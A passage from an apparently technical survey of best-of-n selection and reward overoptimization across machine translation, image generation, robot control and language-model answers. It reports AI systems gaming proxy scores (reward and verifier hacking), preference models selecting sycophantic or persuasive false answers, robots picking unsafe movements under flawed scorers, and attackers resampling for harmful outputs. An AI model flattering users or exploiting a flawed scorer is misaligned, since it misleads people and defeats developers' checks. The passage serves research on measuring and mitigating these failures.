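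These results don't show which pool size maximizes the true reward, because raters saw only one pool size per method. They do show that the proxy reward and the true reward can move in opposite directions between beam search and selection from a pool of 200 or 1,000 candidates. The true reward might already be lower than beam search's at n = 10.

### Metric bias and its remedies

According to Fernandes and colleagues, Amrhein and Sennrich ran MBR decoding with COMET in 2022 to find the metric's weaknesses. The selected translations showed that COMET lacked sensitivity to wrong numbers and names.

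A translation with such an error can be selected. Suppose a German news report says that a flood forced 1,300 people out of their homes, and the model produces three translations.

| Candidate | Similarity to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The flood forced 1,300 people to leave their homes. | 0.80, 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 2. The flood drove 1,300 residents out. | 0.80, 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 3. The flood forced 3,100 residents out of their homes. | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.86 |

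The third candidate wins because it shares wording with both of the others and the metric deducts only 0.04 for the wrong number. If the metric deducted 0.30, the third candidate would average 0.60 and lose. Two of the three candidates have the right number, but this majority doesn't prevent the error because the deduction is so small.

Selecting translations with a metric and then grading them with the same metric gives a system credit for the metric's mistakes. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) address this in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* by selecting with several metrics instead of one. The ratings collected by Fernandes and colleagues also suggest that combining metrics helps, since the tuned reranker combined four metrics and did better than COMET-QE alone on every task. But the reranker also used the translation model's log-probability, which penalizes very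 unusual translations, and the experiment doesn't show which component helped.

As with ensembles of reward models, using several metrics together helps only if they make different mistakes. COMET and COMET-QE are closely related models. BLEURT was trained on ratings collected at WMT, and other metrics are trained on similar data, so a weakness in one is likely to appear in others.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

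WMT's 2024 competition gives a public example of metric bias. Unbabel-Tower70B used MBR decoding with COMET, which the organizers also used in their automatic ranking. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system ranked first automatically in all 11 language pairs. In the human evaluation, it won 8 pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, won 9. A win here means being in the top group of systems that statistical tests couldn't separate.

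The gap is wider in the average human scores. Among the machine translation systems, Unbabel-Tower70B had the highest average outright only for English to Czech.

| Language pair | Automatic place | Place by average human score, machine systems only |
|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 1st | 1st of 15 |
| English–Icelandic | 1st | 3rd of 10 |
| English–Spanish | 1st | 5th of 13 |
| English–Japanese | 1st | 6th of 12 |

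Many of the human averages are close together. In Japanese, the top nine machine systems range only from 89.4 to 91.1 out of 100. Still, no other system had a systematic advantage in automatic evaluation, and Kocmi and colleagues think the shared metric is the likely cause. The competition didn't include the same system without MBR decoding, so we can't tell whether selection improved or worsened the translations. Placing in the top group for 8 pairs is a strong result, and selection may have contributed to it.

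The organizers have since relied less on automatic scores. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favor systems that use reranking or MBR decoding, and said that the human ranking would supersede it. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate all systems except obvious outliers, and to stop dropping weak ones based on automatic scores. Such filtering could remove a system that hadn't used the metrics to select its output while keeping a worse one that had.

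### Choosing among good translations

Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested how well current metrics can pick the best translation. For each of two language pairs, they took about 200 source texts from the 2025 competition and eight human-scored translations of each text by different systems. Of the reference-free metrics, a large version of CometKiwi agreed best with the raters, but it matched their ordering on only about 53% of translation pairs in English–Chinese and 54% in English–Russian.

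Language models that compared two translations at a time did better. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged every pair in both orders, to cancel position bias, and the translation with the most wins was selected. The selected translation was the raters' favorite 20% of the time in Chinese and 36% in Russian, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. The team used this judge in its 2026 entry, with eight candidates from each of two models, but reports no human ratings of that entry.

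Human scores for good translations are noisy, which limits how closely any selector can match them. The eight translations also came from different systems, whereas best-of-n chooses among samples from one model. Even so, a metric that orders 53% of good translations correctly can't add much by choosing among them, and its biases can easily determine which one it picks.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports a seemingly conflicting result, in which reference-based baseline metrics beat large language models on individual segments. Those metrics had a human translation to compare with, whereas a system that selects for a user has only the source and its own candidates.

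### From 1 sample to 1,024

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) tested the largest budget with human ratings in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They drew up to 1,024 translations per sentence from five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, and selected with CometKiwi. Four bilingual raters scored 50 English–Japanese segments for each model on a scale from 0 to 100.

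| Model size (parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

These gains look very different from the losses under COMET-QE. One reason may be the baseline, since Tan and colleagues compared selection with a single random sample, which can be poor, while the earlier teams compared it with beam search. The metrics and translation models were also newer. The small Qwen models probably wrote translations of very uneven quality, so rejecting the bad ones could help a lot. The 32- and 72-billion-parameter models gained only 5 to 6 points.

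Because raters scored only two budgets, quality could have peaked in between, for example by rising to 80 at n = 32 before falling to 74.6. Across the six high-resource language pairs, BLEU and chrF peaked at about 16 to 32 samples and then declined slightly, while the neural metrics kept rising. But BLEU and chrF penalize good translations with unusual wording, so their decline may not reflect worse translations. In Freitag and colleagues' test, selecting with BLEURT lowered BLEU by 9 points, yet raters preferred the selected translations.

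The failure is clearer in English-to-Icelandic translation. As n grew, overlap with the reference dropped substantially for every model except the largest, while all the neural metrics rose. Tan and colleagues attribute this to translations that switch to another language, and they show the selected translations for one sentence.

| Sample budget n | CometKiwi score of the winner | Winning text |
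|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Garbled Icelandic |
| 64 | 0.36 | Garbled Icelandic |
| 256 | 0.41 | Garbled Icelandic with a long passage in Chinese |
| 1,024 | 0.80 | Almost entirely Chinese |

CometKiwi scores a translation using only the source and the translation, so it isn't told which language the user asked for. A fluent Chinese translation can therefore outscore broken Icelandic. Selecting with several neural metrics might not have helped, since all the neural metrics in the test rose together. A language identification program could discard most candidates in the wrong language before scoring. Nobody rated the Icelandic output, so we don't know how much worse it became for readers. For this sentence, the smaller budgets also gave a useless translation.

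Freitag and colleagues plotted a curve over n, up to 1,000 samples, using BLEURT, the same metric that selected the translations. The curve was still rising at the end, as a proxy reward would whether or not people judged the translations to be better. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues collected human preferences at several budgets, and translation researchers could do the same with modest effort. If a system scores 1,024 candidates one after another, on average only about 7.5 of them hold the top score at some point. Raters would need to judge only those 7 or 8 translations per source segment to cover every n from 1 to 1,024. At 22 seconds per segment, the average for WMT's raters in 2024, a test with 750 source segments would take about 34 hours of rating.

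## Image, video and robot-action search

Images, like translations, have no single correct answer to check against. The image studies below mostly evaluate selected images with other learned scores instead of human raters, so they are better evidence that the scores conflict than that people would notice a loss in quality.

A diffusion model is trained to recover real images from copies with added noise. To generate a new image, it starts from random noise and removes a little at each of a few dozen steps. Taking many more steps improves the image very little, as Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. But if the steps add no new randomness, the image depends only on the prompt and the starting noise, and some starting noises give better images than others. Extra computation can therefore go into searching for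 a good starting noise.

The simplest search, best-of-n, draws n noise samples, turns each into an image and returns the one with the highest score. The results from order statistics apply unchanged, and no image becomes more than n times as likely as in a single draw. Local search starts from one random noise sample, tries a few others nearby, moves to the best of them and repeats. Particle methods denoise a group of images, called particles, together. Along the way, they drop partly denoised images with a low predicted reward and copy those with a high one.

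### Selecting by one score and grading by others

Ma and colleagues ran best-of-n on 200 varied prompts with FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, using a search budget large enough for 96 images per prompt. They tried four selection rules, three of which used a single score each. The Aesthetic score rates an image's looks without using the prompt, CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the prompt, and ImageReward predicts human preferences. The fourth rule averaged each image's rank on the three scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that can read images, then graded the winners from 0 to 100.

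| Selection by | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Selecting images by Aesthetic score lowered their CLIPScore, and vice versa, which Ma and colleagues call verifier hacking. Both losses were only about 2%, and Gemini's grade rose in every case, so this is weak evidence of harm. However, Gemini's grade isn't a human rating, and much of its rise came from originality. In a separate run with 64 candidates and the average-rank rule, Gemini's originality score rose from 67.6 to 75.4, while its visual quality score rose only from 93.0 to 93.6.

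The harm is clearer on a benchmark that uses other vision models to check whether an image shows what the prompt asked for. Selecting by Aesthetic lowered the score for correct textures from 0.63 to 0.58, while selecting by ImageReward raised it to 0.74. Aesthetic does not take the prompt into account, so selecting by it is unlikely to make images match the prompt better.

Search also made images less varied. In a simpler setting, where the prompt is just a category such as "Siberian husky", the team selected the images that a classifier recognized most confidently. As the search budget grew, a standard measure of recognizability kept improving, but the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a whole set of generated images with real ones, began to worsen. Individual images became more realistic, but the set covered less of the variety in real photographs.

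Local search lost less variety because each search stays near its own random starting point. When it took larger steps, the distance to real images began to increase again after about 1,000 network evaluations.

### Resampling unfinished images

*Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) presents a particle method designed to avoid overoptimization. The method targets the score tilt from earlier, in which each image's probability under the original model is multiplied by e^(reward/α). It approximates this tilt by repeating these steps until the images are finished.

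1. Propose a slightly less noisy version of each particle, using the reward model to steer the change.
2. Estimate each particle's reward by predicting the finished image in a single jump.
3. Calculate how probable the change is under the original model.
4. Resample the particles, favoring those that do well on both counts.

The jump in step 2 is unreliable early on, when the image is mostly noise, so the method multiplies the reward by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 as the image becomes clearer. This is called tempering. Suppose four particles have predicted rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 4, and the system copies each in proportion to e^reward, leaving out step 3. The last particle would get 76% of the copies without tempering and 37% with a tempering factor of 0.25, so a wrong early estimate does less damage.

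Kim and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with the Aesthetic score and with PickScore, another model of human preference. They report higher target scores than every fine-tuning method they compared it with, and no loss of variety or of scores on reward models that the search didn't use. In a harder test with few reward queries, existing methods lowered scores on the other reward models, while theirs raised both those scores and the target scores by up to 20%. These checks are stricter than grading images with the score used to select them, but they wouldn't reveal a fault shared by several reward models.

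The theory doesn't rule out such a fault. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) explains that, with enough particles, the method samples exactly from the tilted distribution. But, as with text, that distribution also favors whatever the reward model overrates. The method protects more against poor optimization, such as collapsing onto one kind of image, than against a poor reward model.

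Partly denoised images are also hard to score in image editing. *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026) notes that most scorers expect clean images, so scoring after only a few denoising steps is unreliable and scoring after many takes more computation.

### Noise that the model would never draw

Best-of-n returns only what the model itself produced, whether text or an image. A search that adjusts the noise continuously, for example by following the reward model's gradient, doesn't have this safeguard.

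A starting noise of 10,000 independent random numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, almost always has a length (the square root of the sum of squares) between 98 and 102. Gradient steps can push it outside that range, where the diffusion model wasn't trained. Ma and colleagues rescaled the noise after each step to restore its length. But the right length doesn't ensure that the numbers still resemble random noise, since 10,000 copies of the number 1 also have a length of 100.

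Tang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, found that direct optimization sometimes produced high-reward images that the original model would not generate, so they added a penalty on improbable noise. *MIRA* (2025) instead constrains the distribution of the finished images, and reports a win rate above 60% in most head-to-head comparisons with other methods.

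A reward model may respond to changes that mean nothing to a viewer. According to *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025), searching over pixels, or over the compressed version of the image that many models use, tends to raise the reward by producing meaningless noise patterns. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that people could use the search to produce such images to attack scorers, though developers could also train better scorers on them.

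For video, the evidence so far is mostly about training. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for image and video models, reports that annotators often disagree about the same pair of videos, and that reward models trained on these noisy labels learn superficial shortcuts. The survey also covers an analysis of image models in which random speckle could pass for fine texture. Search with the same reward models could favor outputs with the same faults, but it is not known how quickly quality would fall as n grows.

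### Best-of-n for robot actions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short sequence of robot movements. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied selection among such sequences in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They used a simulated robot arm on 60 cases from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark of tasks such as putting an apple on a plate without touching obstacles or a person's hand. They ran each case ten times with n set to 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 75.

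At each decision, the model proposes n movement sequences. A simulator predicts the next five control steps for each, and a scoring rule averages a safety score and a task score. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence and then chooses again, up to 40 times per episode. Each choice changes the situation in which the robot makes the next one, unlike a choice among text answers.

The team introduced three kinds of error into the scoring simulator and left the robot's world unchanged. One added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands.

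The position noise is large compared with the distances that the scoring rule rewards. Moving the gripper 8 cm closer to the target object earns all the points available for approaching it, so a sequence can score well just because the noise shifted the object toward the gripper. At n = 75, the selected sequences had an average predicted reward of 0.190, but only 0.020 when rescored in the accurate simulator.

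Averaged over all 60 cases and all three errors, best-of-75 was still slightly better than no selection, though scorer error removed much of the benefit. Safe completion, meaning that the robot finished the task without breaking any safety rule, rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, and episodes with a violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, best-of-75 raised safe completion to 49.8% and cut episodes with a violation to 4.5%.

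The declines appeared only in some groups of tasks. On the hardest human-safety tasks, with the over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The team picked such groups after seeing the results, and each of these figures comes from 50 episodes. With 18 runs per case instead of ten, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%. But the predicted reward also fell in that group, so this isn't a clear case of quality falling as the proxy rises. Obstacle avoidance with position noise fits that pattern better. Between n = 30 and n = 75, the predicted reward rose, the accurate reward fell slightly, and safe completion dropped from 32% to 20%.

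### Why a safety filter isn't enough

An unsafe movement can be selected because the simulator misses the violation, or because the simulator predicts it but the task score outweighs the penalty. The second can happen even with a perfect simulator. Under the published formula, a violation in one of the five predicted steps subtracts 0.1, while meeting a new goal adds 0.3.

To isolate violations that the simulator missed, Khattar and colleagues applied a stricter rule to saved decisions. It discarded every sequence with a predicted violation and chose the one with the best task score among the rest. With position noise, the number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. Some of that increase may have come from 268 decisions that the team left out of the count at n = 5 because the rule found no apparently safe sequence. At n = 75 all decisions were counted, and the additional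 ones may have been more dangerous. Still, a filter that relies on the simulator's predictions cannot remove violations that the simulator misses.

### Softer selection and refitted weights

The team then tried soft best-of-n at n = 75 with four values of the inverse temperature, here called β. Each result covers 600 episodes.

| Scorer error | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
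|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 44.5% | 45.8% (β = 2) | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Under-responsive arm | 48.7% | 53.0% (β = 16) | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Over-responsive arm | 47.8% | 52.2% (β = 8) | 9.5% | 7.2% |

No single β was best for both measures under every type of error. The largest gain in safe completion, 4.4 points, is about 1.5 standard errors if the episodes are independent, so some of it may be luck. Two of the soft results beat the 49.8% that best-of-75 reached with an accurate simulator. That could also be luck, or it could be because the accurate simulator's score covers only the next five steps and is therefore itself a proxy for finishing the task safely.

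The second remedy changed how the safety and task scores combine. For each type of error, the team fitted two weights that maximized the accurate reward on saved decisions. They compared these with equal weights, using soft selection at β = 16 for both. The fitted weights were not rescaled, so they also changed how sharply selection favored high scores.

| Scorer error | Fitted safety weight | Fitted task weight | Safe completion, equal → fitted | Violations, equal → fitted |
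|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 0 | 8.4 | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| Under-responsive arm | 6.8 | 5.4 | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Over-responsive arm | 5.8 | 12.1 | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |

With position noise, the fitted rule gave no weight to predicted violations, and violations went up. The team fitted and tested this rule on the same 60 cases, which should have biased the result in its favor. For the two arm errors, the team fitted the weights on only three cases and tested them on the other 57, which may explain why the weights transferred poorly to the under-responsive arm.

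### Robot planners with learned rewards

Khattar and colleagues chose their scorer's errors by hand, whereas Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied errors that arose from training on comparisons of robot behavior. In one test, a simulated arm had to open a drawer, and the candidates were noisy copies of an action from a policy trained on demonstrations. A single noisy action earned an average return of 755, but best-of-16 with a scorer trained on 500 comparisons earned 530. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat a single noisy action at every n.

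They also tested a planner that samples 256 action sequences, weights them by e^(score/λ) and carries out the first action of the weighted average. A lower λ optimizes the score more strongly. On each task, the change in true return roughly followed the law that Gao and colleagues found for text, a·d − b·d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the unweighted samples. But the return fell from the start on two of the five tasks and rose throughout on one.

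High accuracy on ordinary comparisons did not predict success under harder search. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of drawer clips without knowing the true returns, marked 55 pairs "can't tell", and agreed with the true order on 97.6% of the rest. The resulting scorer reached 97% accuracy on held-out pairs. Yet with harder search the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the original policy opened it every time. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all the pairs by true return, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs, but when they left out those 55 pairs, it never opened. The scorer probably failed because the planner has to choose among similar actions, and the researcher's labels lacked those close calls.

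They therefore suggest testing the scorer on the planner's own candidates. The developer picks the better candidate in each of 100 pairs and counts how often the scorer agrees. If it agrees on 75%, and the scores are roughly normally distributed, its correlation with the true return is sin(π · (0.75 − 0.5)), or about 0.71. The planner then limits its search according to that correlation, and doesn't search at all if the scorer does no better than chance. When true returns determined the better candidate, this method opened the drawer in every run, but its average return was 840, compared with 898 for the original policy without search.

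Collecting labels on the planner's own attempts helped more. When Bakshi and Bose replaced half of the 500 comparisons with new ones from those attempts, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. It reached 975 when they also subtracted the disagreement among five scorers from the average score.

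## What selection from very large pools amplifies

Two scorers can produce the same average quality and still differ in how often they favor flattery, padding or dangerous advice. A pool of thousands contains answers that the reference model almost never gives, so a developer who has read a few hundred ordinary answers probably hasn't seen them.

### Rare traits in large pools

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the reference model's answers has some trait, such as an invented legal citation. A pool of n answers contains at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9999^n, which is 34% at n = 4,096. Best-of-4,096 therefore returns an answer with the trait at most 34% of the time, and it reaches that rate if the scorer always ranks such answers first. The factor-n limit gives a looser bound of 41%.

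| Sample budget n | Trait always ranked first | Trait spread evenly over the top 1% of scores | Scorer ignores the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 0.16% | 0.15% | 0.01% |
| 256 | 2.5% | 0.92% | 0.01% |
| 4,096 | 34% | 1.0% | 0.01% |

The middle column levels off because the winner of a large pool nearly always comes from the top 1% of scores, where 1 answer in 100 has the trait. A rare trait therefore becomes common among winners only if answers with the trait tend to outscore the other high-scoring answers.

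Much weaker selection can amplify a common trait. The best-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth.

### Sycophancy in pools of 32 and 4,096

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether selection increases sycophancy in responses from Anthropic's models of the time. Those models are long out of date, but few later tests have used pools as large.

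GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers from human preference data for 23 features, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which answer people had preferred. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive.

Selection can amplify a 56% pairwise preference, which is a lead of 0.24 points under the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula. Suppose half of the answers agree with a mistaken user and get this bonus, and scores otherwise follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. Best-of-n then selects an agreeing answer 64% of the time at n = 64 and 71% at n = 4,096.

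In the first selection experiment, a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful wrote 32 answers per prompt, and the preference model used to train Claude 2 chose among them. For comparison, the team made a second, truth-seeking selector from the same preference model by starting each conversation with a request for truthful answers and the assistant's acceptance. The ordinary preference model consistently chose more sycophantic answers than the truth-seeking one. But the answers it chose were still less likely than unselected answers to adopt a user's wrong guess or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

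In the larger experiment, the researchers told the model to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 answers to each of 266 common misconceptions. Selection with the Claude 2 preference model again reduced sycophancy, but less than the truth-seeking version and much less than an ideal selector that always prefers a truthful answer. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer it selected was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the ideal selector. Because the ideal selector fails only when the pool contains no truthful answer, a truthful answer was available for about three-quarters of these misconceptions, and the preference model selected a sycophantic one in about two-thirds of those cases.

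Large pools also helped the team produce persuasive falsehoods. They used another preference model to pick the best of 4,096 sycophantic answers, then compared the selected answers with corrections. The Claude 2 preference model scored the sycophantic answer above a short human-written correction 95% of the time, partly because the correction had no explanation and the sycophantic answer was the most convincing of thousands. When the correction also explained the user's mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

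### Why selection can push in either direction

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived an exact formula for how best-of-n changes the rate of any trait:

rate after selection − rate before = n · Cov(trait, u^(n−1)),

where the trait is 1 if an answer has it and 0 otherwise, and u is the answer's score quantile. This is the quantile identity with the trait in place of the true reward. Selection makes a trait more common if answers with the trait have a higher average u^(n−1) than answers without it. It does nothing if the reference model always or never shows the trait.

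One study measured how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to agree with the user and 64 when instructed to correct the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the proportion was similar for three open reward models with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters. The study then applied best-of-n to a different model's answers. Sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

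This may explain the mixed results of 2023, since an average over all prompts can hide changes in opposite directions. But the measured share may be somewhat off, because the two instructions also change an answer's style, and the reward models may have responded to an encouraging tone. Shapira and colleagues also note that companies often use much larger reward models than these.

The average score of agreeing answers can wrongly predict whether best-of-n favors them at large n. Shapira and colleagues give an example of such a reversal for training with a KL penalty, and a similar one works for best-of-n. Suppose half of the answers correct the user and score 1, 45% agree clumsily and score 0, and 5% agree very persuasively and score 3. Corrections have the higher average score, 1 against 0.3, but at large n the top-scoring answer is almost always one that agrees persuasively.

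| Sample budget n | Selected answer agrees with the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 16 | 56% |
| 64 | 96% |

A developer who tested only up to n = 4 would conclude that the scorer cures sycophancy.

One remedy for sycophancy is to subtract a penalty from the score of answers that agree with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which this reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. But the penalty needs a program that detects agreement, and selection from a large pool can find answers that the program misses, such as ones that agree through selective framing. Newer benchmarks test other forms of sycophancy. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), SYCON Bench measures how quickly a model gives in to repeated pressure, and ELEPHANT measures excessive validation of how users want to see themselves.

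### Length, formatting and confident tone

Style is easier to measure than sycophancy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts features such as characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers in an answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between uncorrected reward scores and answer length.

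If scores and lengths are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3 among the answers to one prompt, the winner's length averages 0.3 times its score, with both measured in standard deviations from the mean. The winner is then 0.53 standard deviations longer than average at n = 16, 0.85 at n = 256 and 1.09 at n = 4,096. Nearly half of the increase in length at n = 4,096 occurs by n = 16.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured drift directly in *BiasReducer*. Two small models wrote up to 256 answers to each prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model selected among them. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the selected answers for quality from 1 to 10 and marked those that were needlessly long. The team then repeated the selection after editing the reward model's final layer, which turns its internal features into a score. The edit weakens the features linked to traits such as length,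 formatting, confidence and sycophancy.

| Reference model and scorer | Words, n = 16 → 256 | Needlessly long, n = 16 → 256 | Quality, n = 16 → 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original scorer | 246 → 265 | 65% → 65% | 4.84 → 4.96 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited scorer | 221 → 228 | 55% → 59% | 4.97 → 4.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original scorer | 263 → 267 | 70% → 74% | 4.16 → 4.43 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited scorer | 225 → 225 | 57% → 62% | 4.39 → 4.49 |

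The drift between 16 and 256 samples was small, at most 8% in length, and quality didn't fall. The comparison has no results for n = 1, so it misses any drift within the first 16 samples. The choice of scorer mattered more than the pool size, since the edit shortened the selected answers by 10% to 16% without lowering their judged quality.

Style did affect the scorer's ratings, even though the drift was small. On a test of human comparisons where style and preference conflict, the original Mistral reward model matched people's choices only 20% of the time, and the edited one 56%. There is less evidence about confident tone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists overconfidence among the known biases of reward models, but Liu and colleagues' best-of-n results cover only quality and length.

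Correcting for length also has drawbacks. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), best-of-n selected shorter answers with a corrected reward model than with an ordinary one. But *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can shift optimization pressure to others. It also cites evidence that two common corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

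### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Rare behavior can appear across a large number of queries even without a scorer. A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries before users send it millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast behavior at large scale. For each query, they estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. Even a query that the model almost always refuses can have a p above zero.

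1. Convert each p into −log(−log p), which rises with p and can take any value.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest values.
3. Fit a straight line between these values and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, which gives a forecast of the highest p among n queries.

For example, suppose p is one in a million for the top 1 in 100 queries and one in 10,000 for the top 1 in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the line implies that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% for the top 1 in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top 1 in 100,000.

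The team tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast for up to 90,000. The forecast of the highest p was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the values.

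Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful text, which is quick to compute. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50%. All the tests assumed that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, which won't hold if attackers adapt.

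A developer who uses best-of-n has a similar problem, because the result depends on the top of a distribution that a small sample barely covers. Jones and colleagues assume that this top part has a regular shape. That assumption could fail without warning for a learned scorer, because Gui and colleagues proved that quality can still collapse as the pool grows, however large the pool already is. Jones and colleagues extrapolate the probability of the harm itself, whereas extrapolating the scores of a best-of-n pool would forecast how high the winner scores but not whether it is good.

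### Choosing the extreme answer and merely producing it

If a million users each ask one question and get a single answer, about 100 of them see the trait that appears in 1 of 10,000 answers, from volume alone. If each gets the best of 4,096 answers, about 336,000 see the trait when the scorer always ranks it first, and still only about 100 when the scorer ignores it. The system generates the trait about 410,000 times either way, but when the scorer ignores it, nearly all of those answers are never shown to users.

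Changing the scorer or lowering n can remove the excess over 100, but reducing the 100 itself requires changing the reference model or filtering its answers. An attacker who resamples the same request until one answer is useful does the selecting instead of the scorer, so drawing enough samples is sufficient to get a useful answer.

To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs the trait's rate before selection. If a trait appears in 1 in 10,000 answers, 500 ordinary samples have only a 5% chance of including it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimates of harmful-answer rates this low from 500 samples, using importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model gives harmful answers to a prompt 20% of the time, and each is 2,000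 times as likely as under the original model, the original rate is 0.20/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. By the factor-n limit, best-of-64 could then return a harmful answer to that prompt at most 0.64% of the time.

### Reachable and usual behavior

Finding a trait by searching thousands of answers shows that the model can produce it, but not how often users encounter it. Sharma and colleagues instructed the model to be sycophantic in their 4,096-sample experiment, so the 75% figure describes what a preference model selects from a deliberately bad pool. It is weak evidence of how often Claude users received sycophantic answers in 2023.

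Even counting the answers with the trait in an ordinary pool gives only a rough estimate of its rate. If 1 answer among 4,096 has the trait, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 160,000 to about 1 in 700. If none has it, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,400.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that make a model fail, finds failures without measuring how likely they are. Their method, RareTrap, estimates this probability by moving toward more extreme behavior in stages and multiplying the probabilities of the stages. If 10% of prompts pass the first stage, 10% of similar prompts pass the second and 20% then reach the target, the estimate is 0.2%. They used RareTrap to study excessively long or repetitive answers in 12 models,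 including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates depend on the artificial distribution that the prompts come from, so Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as rates in actual use.

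## Training a model to imitate best-of-n

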